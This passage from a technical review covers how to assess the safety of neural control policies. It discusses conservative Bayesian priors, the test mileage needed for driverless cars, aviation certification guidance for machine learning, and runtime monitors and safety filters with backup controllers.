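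Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, warn against choosing a prior for mathematical convenience. Such a choice may do no harm when there are plenty of data, but with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody has justified.

### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend, which is a confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε. Among the many priors consistent with that statement, the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence that the failure probability is at most p, where p is larger than ε.

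If every run has passed, this prior is easy to find. The weight θ must lie between 0 and ε. Systems at ε are the least likely of these to pass the test, so the claim gets the least support if all of θ lies there. The remaining weight, 1 − θ, can lie anywhere above ε. It does the most damage just above p, where a system violates the claim but still has the best chance of passing. The confidence in the claim is therefore at least

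θ(1 − ε)ᴺ / [θ(1 − ε)ᴺ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᴺ].

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.000001, p = 0.00001 and N = 100,000, the two powers are about 0.905 and 0.368, which gives

0.814/(0.814 + 0.037) ≈ 95.7%.

The result depends strongly on θ:

| Confidence before the test, θ | Confidence after 100,000 passes | Passes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 71% | 327,000 |
| 90% | 95.7% | 83,000 |

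The method needs fewer runs than testing alone only if θ is above about 56%. Even when θ is 90%, most of the final confidence existed before the test.

Passed runs can never raise the guaranteed confidence in ε itself above θ, because the remaining weight could lie just above ε, where systems pass almost exactly as often as those at ε. For any limit stricter than ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero. The defective test system fails exactly once in a million runs, so it would meet the claimed limit of one in 100,000, but the assessor would never learn of the defect.

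The least favourable prior is different when the question is how likely the next run is to fail, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Before any test, the worst case puts probability θ on a failure probability of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on systems that always fail. They apply this to a common informal argument, in which an engineer who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ treats 10⁻³ as certain. In the worst case, the chance of failure is about 10⁻², ten times what the engineer assumed.

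The protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence from its development supported that figure. A review of the whole plant showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. Extensive testing later supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

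### What could justify θ for a neural policy

Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed the same kind of verification, and starting from the fraction that turned out to have no safety faults after long operation. Neural policies have little such history, and what exists is discouraging. Only two of the 12 learned policies that GS and colleagues tested met a limit of 5%, and the ε in the example is 50,000 times stricter.

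A proof for the closed loop could support a high θ. The assessor would then have to estimate the probability that the plant model is accurate enough and that the verifier made no mistake. Passed simulations also help, but only to the extent that the simulator reproduces rare failures. The assessor must not use the same runs both to choose θ and as part of N.

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues draw the earlier evidence mainly from the parts that don't learn. Manufacturers often add a simple safety subsystem that can, for example, stop the car, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. θ then describes the whole car, and the neural policy alone may deserve much less confidence.

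### Driverless cars and new versions

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They suppose that a manufacturer aims to make a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the manufacturer's goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure, which uses no prior, is 275 million.

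After a death during the test, the least favourable prior puts θ on almost perfect cars, because those cars are the least likely to cause a death. If the prior allowed a failure probability of exactly zero, a single failure would permanently reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. Even so, after one death, it takes 3.88 billion miles to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

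The same paper also examines how far the record of one software version can support the next, which matters for companies such as Waymo that pool miles from many versions. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further testing to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse, the new version needs 19 million miles of testing, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million.

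The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed because the assessor has no direct evidence about the new version, only a belief about how it compares with the old one. Extra miles by the old version can even weaken the case for the new one, because a very long perfect record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for the new one to be less safe.

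### Building confidence through limited operation

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) try to support a more modest claim, that the system will get through its next period of operation without an accident. They start with a prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause an accident. If that probability is 90%, the chance of operating without an accident for any future period is at least 90%, even before the system has been used.

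Safe operation then raises it. Suppose the system has completed T runs, and let s be the chance that a faulty system would have done so. The chance of completing another 5T runs is

(0.9 + 0.1s⁶)/(0.9 + 0.1s).

This chance is lowest, at 94%, when s is about 0.69. A much worse system would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably survive the next period too. Under Littlewood and Strigini's prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the chance of lasting five times as long again is only one in six. The difference comes entirely from the 90% belief that the system is free of faults.

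An operator can use this result to introduce a system gradually. With a fixed number of vehicles, two months of safe operation would support about 94% confidence in the next ten months. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of time. The total then reaches six times its current value when the operating time has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.45, so a year of safe operation supports the same confidence for only about the next year and a half.

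Bishop and colleagues think the method suits vehicles with simple tasks in controlled places, such as heavy trucks in a mine. They think a very simple system could plausibly have a substantial probability of being free of faults, but a car's control software generally couldn't, because it is complex and relies on machine learning. Over short periods, high confidence that the failure probability is very low can be used instead. Frequent updates break the assumption that the failure probability stays constant, unless the developer can show that the updates don't reduce safety.

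The method also can't be used after an accident, because a system with no faults could not have caused one. This limit is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents, and the operator will then need a different method.

### When the risk depends on the road

These calculations assume that every mile carries the same risk. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) calls this clearly implausible, since a car might drive most of its test miles on quiet motorways and then go into service in busy cities. Popov's multivariate model gives each driving condition its own accident rate, and it treats the share of miles driven in each condition as uncertain and estimates it from the data. The model then multiplies each condition's rate by its share of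 miles and adds the results to get the overall accident rate.

In one invented example, five cars drive a total of 500 miles without an accident:

| Condition | Expected share of miles, before | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Miles driven | Expected share of miles, after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.6 | 127 | 22.8% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5 | 123 | 22.2% | 2.2 |
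| 3 | 40% | 1.3 | 109 | 24.8% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.0 | 76 | 17.7% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5 | 65 | 12.5% | 2.1 |

The prior for the accident rate in condition 1 has a mean of 2/301 per mile, as if the assessor had seen about two accidents in 301 miles. After 127 test miles in that condition without an accident, the mean falls to 2/428. The prior for the share of miles driven in each condition works like a record of 100 earlier miles, ten of them in condition 1. Adding the test miles brings the record to 600 miles, 137 of them in condition 1.

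The estimated rate falls in every condition, yet the expected overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. The cars spent more time than expected in the most dangerous condition, which raised the predicted share of future driving there. If the predicted shares had stayed the same, the expected overall rate would have fallen to 1.95.

Before the test, the assessor was 82% confident that the overall rate was below 3 per 1,000 miles. A model with a single rate raises this to 91%, while Popov's model lowers it to 76%. Conservative Bayesian inference would leave it at 82%, so it is also more optimistic than Popov's model here. (Popov reports 93% for the conservative method, but that calculation places θ at a rate of 1 per 1,000 miles instead of 3, which is not the least favourable choice.)

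Whether the pessimism is justified depends on why the cars drove where they did. If they went wherever their passengers wanted, the new shares are evidence about future use. But if testers deliberately chose difficult roads, the assessor should combine the new accident rates with the old shares, because the new shares aren't evidence about future use. Popov's model makes this possible because it keeps accident rates separate from shares. An assessor can also use it to predict the risk in a new city with a different mix of conditions, which a single overall rate doesn't allow.

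The model also makes strong assumptions, as Popov acknowledges. It treats the accident rates in different conditions as independent, so an accident in rain would not change the estimated risk in sunshine, even though the same fault could cause accidents in both. A single-rate model is at the opposite extreme, in effect counting every mile as if the car had driven it in all conditions at once. The rates are probably partly linked, but Popov leaves open how an assessor should decide how closely.

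The model also assumes that the risk is the same throughout each condition. Suppose an assessor of the defective test system treats starts between 0.85 and 0.95 as one condition. If the starts are evenly spread over that range, the failure rate is one in 50,000. If the starts in use all lie between 0.89 and 0.91, the rate rises to one in 10,000, but the model would not reflect the increase because the condition is still the same.

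A second paper by Popov, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025), proposes that each car combine accident rates learned from the whole fleet with its own mix of conditions. A manufacturer could then recall only the cars whose use makes them too dangerous. Popov found no public accident data detailed enough to try this, so the paper's examples are invented too.

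### Development evidence in aviation

Certifying aircraft software still does not require a measured failure rate and relies on evidence about how developers built and checked the program. The current guidance, DO-178C, requires developers to meet objectives such as tracing code back to requirements and testing it against them. The objectives are stricter at levels where a software failure would be more serious. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that the guidance explicitly states that meeting the objectives for a given level does not imply a failure rate.

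Daniels and Tudor defend this approach. Like Ladkin, they point out that a program's behaviour depends on stored data and on the environment, so its chance of success usually changes from one run to the next. For example, a program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and then fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could have run for 35,040 hours without failing by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. These examples don't rule out statistics for independent runs drawn from the operational distribution. Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant chance of success may be a fair assumption for a simple safety interlock that stores no data.

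Their main evidence is the service record. They found no accident in nearly 30 years of passenger service in which an aircraft was destroyed because software developed under DO-178C or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements. The record is impressive, but it excludes accidents in which the requirements were wrong, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It also averages over many programs, and a new program could be worse than average. By the zero-failure bound, a billion flight hours without such an accident would limit the average rate to about three per billion hours.

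This kind of evidence is harder to produce for a neural network, because nobody writes its weights to satisfy individual requirements. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly notes that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, and that the system's performance depends heavily on those data.

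In guidance from March 2024, EASA therefore asks for additional evidence. If the safety assessment needs numbers, the developer should provide a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure occurs. One option is to measure the network's error on the data used to develop it and add a limit on how much larger the error could be on new data. A learned component may need a failure probability that DO-178C does not assign to ordinary software. EASA cautions that these errors are averages, so a low error could hide a defect like the one in the test system. It also acknowledges that machine learning probabilities are still difficult to connect with safety analysis.

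In the guidance, EASA also said it would initially accept no machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft systems, which cover the most dangerous failures. Once a system is in service, the developer should collect data to check that the assumptions behind its approval still hold, such as assumptions about its operating conditions.

The 2024 guidance did not cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train many control policies. EASA (2026) added it in a proposed new version that was open for comment until August. An industry standard, ED-324, is also in preparation, but The Air Current reports that its first version will cover only networks that were trained on examples with known answers and have stopped learning. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two organisations writing it, planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later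 listed it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and listed a study of what reinforcement learning would require, due in June 2027.

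## Runtime monitors and verified backup controllers

An engineer can guarantee a system's safety without verifying its policy by adding a simple backup controller and a monitor. At every step, the monitor lets the policy act only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes control. The proof covers the monitor and the backup, so the policy can be a neural network of any size.

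The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as it would have done whatever the reason for the dive.

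### The switching rule

The monitor needs a recoverable set R, which contains only safe states. From every state in R, the backup must lead to another state in R, whatever the disturbance does within its limits. A certifier can calculate such a set with reachability methods. At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. Measure the state x and read the action u that the policy proposes.
2. Use the plant's equation to calculate every next state that u could lead to.
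3. If all of these states are in R, carry out u.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup's action instead.

Suppose the next state in the test system is x + u + w, where the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in either direction, and the backup is u = −0.5x. From any state in [−1, 1], the backup leads to a state between −0.6 and 0.6, so R can be the interval [−1, 1]. The monitor accepts an action if x + u is between −0.9 and 0.9. If the policy has the defect, it outputs u = 1.1 at x = 0.9. This would move the state to about 2, so the monitor applies the backup action, −0.45, instead, and the state moves to between 0.35 and 0.55.

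Suppose the current state is in R. If the monitor accepts the policy's action, the next state is also in R, because the monitor checked that every possible next state is in R. If it overrides the action, the next state is still in R, because the backup controller keeps the system in R. A run that starts in R therefore stays there and never reaches an unsafe state, since R contains none.

This argument holds however the policy chose u, even if the policy is badly trained, acts at random or contains a backdoor that no test could find. Hobbs and colleagues point out that developers can also change the policy without repeating the proof.

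### Safe now but already lost

In many systems, R is smaller than the set of safe states. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but braking can't prevent the crash.

The same thing happens in the test system if the plant is unstable and the backup is weak. Suppose the next state is 2x + u and the backup's action can't exceed 0.5 in either direction. From x = 0.6, the best it can do is 0.7, then 0.9, then 1.3, which is unsafe. The backup can keep the system safe only if it takes over while x is between −0.5 and 0.5.

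*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes confusing the two sets as a common error, because a monitor that waits until the state has left R intervenes too late. The paper also requires a backup that can act more strongly than the policy, since otherwise the backup can't undo what the policy did.

R can be hard to write down for a complicated plant. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the monitor can simulate the backup instead. The monitor accepts the policy's action if taking it for one step and then switching to the backup would keep the plant safe and bring it to a small set of states where the backup can keep it indefinitely, such as a parking bay.

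### What the certifier must still know

The policy can stay opaque, but the proof still depends on four other assumptions. The last row of the table uses the unstable plant, and the other rows use the plant x + u + w.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | How the certifier can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's equation is right | A fault in the plant moves the state from 0.9 to 2, even under the backup | Compare predictions with recorded states, which can miss a rare fault |
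| The disturbance is at most 0.1 | A push of 0.5 moves an accepted state of 0.9 to 1.4 | Measure disturbances, which can miss rare large ones |
| The measured state is right | The sensor reads 0.5 when the state is 0.9, so the monitor accepts u = 0.3 and the state reaches about 1.2 | Test the sensors in the conditions of use |
| The run starts in R | A start at 0.6 is safe but the backup can't hold it | Check the state before giving the policy control |

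The monitor makes a defect in the policy harmless, but it doesn't protect against the same defect in the plant.

A margin can cover limited sensor errors. If the reading can be wrong by up to 0.2, the monitor in the first example should accept an action only if the reading plus u lies between −0.7 and 0.7. The margin has to cover the worst sequence of errors, which random simulation may not find. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 rover trajectories from each of many starting states, with random position errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the team's exact calculation found.

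The researchers also used the calculation to decide when the rover needs better measurements. With its headlights off, the possible error in its position grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. They calculated how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, and had it switch on the lights before that time ran out.

### Simplex, shields and safety filters

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the traditional version keeps control permanently once it takes over. The paper's version can return control to the neural policy, and it retrains the policy during operation so that the backup takes over less often.

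Simplex normally requires a proof that the backup controller is safe, which rules out many controllers that work well in practice. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* by checking a specific rescue plan at each step. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In their simulations, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The method still requires a model of the plant.

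Researchers in reinforcement learning usually call such a mechanism a shield, and control engineers call it a safety filter. Some filters replace the policy's action with the backup's, while others replace it with the nearest acceptable action. When the defective policy proposes 1.1 at x = 0.9, the nearest action the monitor would accept is 0, which leaves the state near 0.9. Using 0 interferes less with the policy's task than the backup's −0.45, but it keeps the system closer to danger.

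*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on a filter that smoothly blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. In September 2024, the filter completed all 14 test points on a modified F-16, including some in which pilots deliberately pushed against the safety limits. Even if these had been 14 random runs, the zero-failure bound would only put the failure probability below about 19%. The safety argument therefore depends mainly on the filter's model of the aircraft.

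### How often filters intervene

A safety filter should be judged by how often it intervenes as well as how often it fails, because one that always chose the backup controller would be safe but would never let the main policy act. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a simulated chase between two aircraft. The pursued aircraft's policy was to fly straight, and the filter turned the aircraft when a collision otherwise seemed unavoidable. The pursuer either steered directly at the other aircraft or used a learned strategy.

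| Description of the chase | Pursuer | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | Direct | 17.8% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 3 variables | Learned | 21.5% | 0.4% | 6.9% |
| 6 variables | Direct | 14.0% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| 6 variables | Learned | 16.0% | 7.8% | 6.2% |

An accurate grid calculation showed that every run began in a state from which the aircraft could escape any pursuer. The remaining collisions therefore probably came from the filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of the dangerous region. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their training equation never marks a dangerous state as safe, but the trained network only approximates that solution. The override proof doesn't apply to such a filter unless someone verifies the set it uses.

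They also tested the filter with a wrong model by making the pursuer faster and the other aircraft slower than the filter assumed. The collision rate stayed about the same until the speed error roughly equalled the safety margin used in training. With a margin of 0.05, for example, the filter tolerated speed errors of about 5%.

Filters that haven't been proved safe can still be useful in harder settings. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests one on robots whose policies turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The filter reduced the share of runs with collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the share that completed the task safely from 29.4% to 50.4%.

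Even with a correct model, a filter can prevent a system from doing its job. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway, where a faster obstacle repeatedly swept through and the only shelter was a pocket in the side wall. They compared three filters that used the same backup controller, which drove the robot into the pocket. Model predictive shielding, which considers switching to the backup after a single step, overrode the policy on 44.7% of steps. A filter based on barrier functions overrode it on 71.2% of steps. Both kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and it never reached its goal.

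The third filter, gatekeeper, also considers switching later, up to ten seconds ahead. It intervened on only 12.5% of steps, and the robot reached the goal. But gatekeeper has to predict the policy's actions over that period, whereas the override proof needs only the next action. If the prediction is wrong, the robot may end up where the backup can't save it.

Verification can also reduce how often a shield must intervene. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a robot's policy into a large network that interprets images and instructions and a small one, with two layers of 32 units, that chooses the action. The small network receives simple safety measurements, such as distances to obstacles, and a short list of numbers from the large network. A verifier looks for regions where the small network never chooses a forbidden action, whatever the large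 network sends. The shield is needed only outside those regions.

Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations and few overrides in three simulated settings. The size of the uncertified region gives only a loose limit on how often the shield acts, because the robot may spend much of its time there. If the region covers 1% of possible inputs but the robot meets some inputs 50 times as often as uniform sampling would, the shield could be active on up to half of all steps. The certifier must also show that avoiding the forbidden actions is enough to prevent a collision.

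### Monitoring a certificate when the plant is unknown

Without the plant's equation, the monitor can't calculate the next states. One response is to learn a model and allow for its errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does this with a safety proof that doesn't depend on the policy, but it assumes that the engineer already has a linear backup controller and a set of states that the system never leaves under that controller.

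*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no model of the system. It starts with a barrier certificate B, which is learned from recorded runs and may be wrong. The safety proof requires that B never rise on average from one step to the next, and a monitor tests this condition while the system operates.

The test works like a series of bets against the certificate. The evidence M starts at 1, and after each step the monitor updates it:

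Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ · (1 + λₜ(B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ))).

The monitor can base the stake λₜ on earlier steps, but must set it before observing the next state. Keeping the stake between 0 and 1/B(xₜ) ensures that M never becomes negative. If the certificate is right, B doesn't rise on average, so neither does M, however the monitor sets its stakes. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α.

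The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid because the false-alarm limit holds even though the monitor checks after every step and can stop at any time. The Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't allow this repeated checking. The limit applies to each run separately, so 1,000 runs with a correct certificate could produce about 50 false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs below 5% would mean raising the threshold from 20 to 20,000.

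Suppose B starts at 0.01 and rises by 5% at every step. With the largest allowed stake, each step multiplies M by 1.05, and the alarm comes at step 62, when B is about 0.2. If B starts at 0.1, M is only 10 when B reaches 1, the level of the unsafe set, so no alarm has sounded. Cao and colleagues adjust the stake based on recent changes in B and stop betting while B is falling. This helps when B goes up and down, but not when it only rises.

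An alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the system, not that a failure is coming. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulations, an added disturbance invalidated the certificate, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although no run left the safe set. A run can also fail without an alarm, as the method limits false alarms but not missed ones.

### Why an alarm can come too late

Evidence takes time to accumulate, so an alarm can come too late. In another simulation, the certificate was wrong from the start, but M took about 300 steps to reach the threshold. Without intervention, 42.9% of runs became unsafe within 400 steps. Stopping each run at the alarm, using a threshold that was stricter early in the run, reduced this only to 22.7%.

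Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm that had to stay inside a box. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push, and locked the arm's brakes when the monitor raised an alarm. Without the monitor, the arm left the box in 46.1% of 180 faulty runs. The table compares three thresholds, all with α = 10%. The warning time is the median over runs in which an alarm came before the arm would have left the box.

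| Threshold for M | Limit on false alarms | Faulty runs that still left the box | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 10.6% | 2.6 seconds |
| Always 10 | 10% | 22.2% | 3.2 seconds |
| Falls from about 550 to 10 | 10% | 36.1% | 2.5 seconds |

None of the thresholds produced an alarm in 30 runs without a fault. The lowest threshold gave the best protection, but using it means giving up the 10% limit on false alarms. Even with that threshold, the arm sometimes left the box after 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence. The warning times exclude these runs.

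Few of the faulty runs completed their task, whether or not they were stopped. Locking the brakes is a plausible way to keep a robot arm safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and without a model of its dynamics, nobody can prove that any other backup would work after the alarm.

No threshold would let the monitor catch the test system's defect in time. Suppose the monitor uses B(x) = x² and a run starts at 0.9. Cao and colleagues' rule places no bet on the first step, so M is still 1 when the state jumps to 2. Even with the largest allowed stake, M would reach only 4/0.81, or about 4.9, and by then the system would already have failed.
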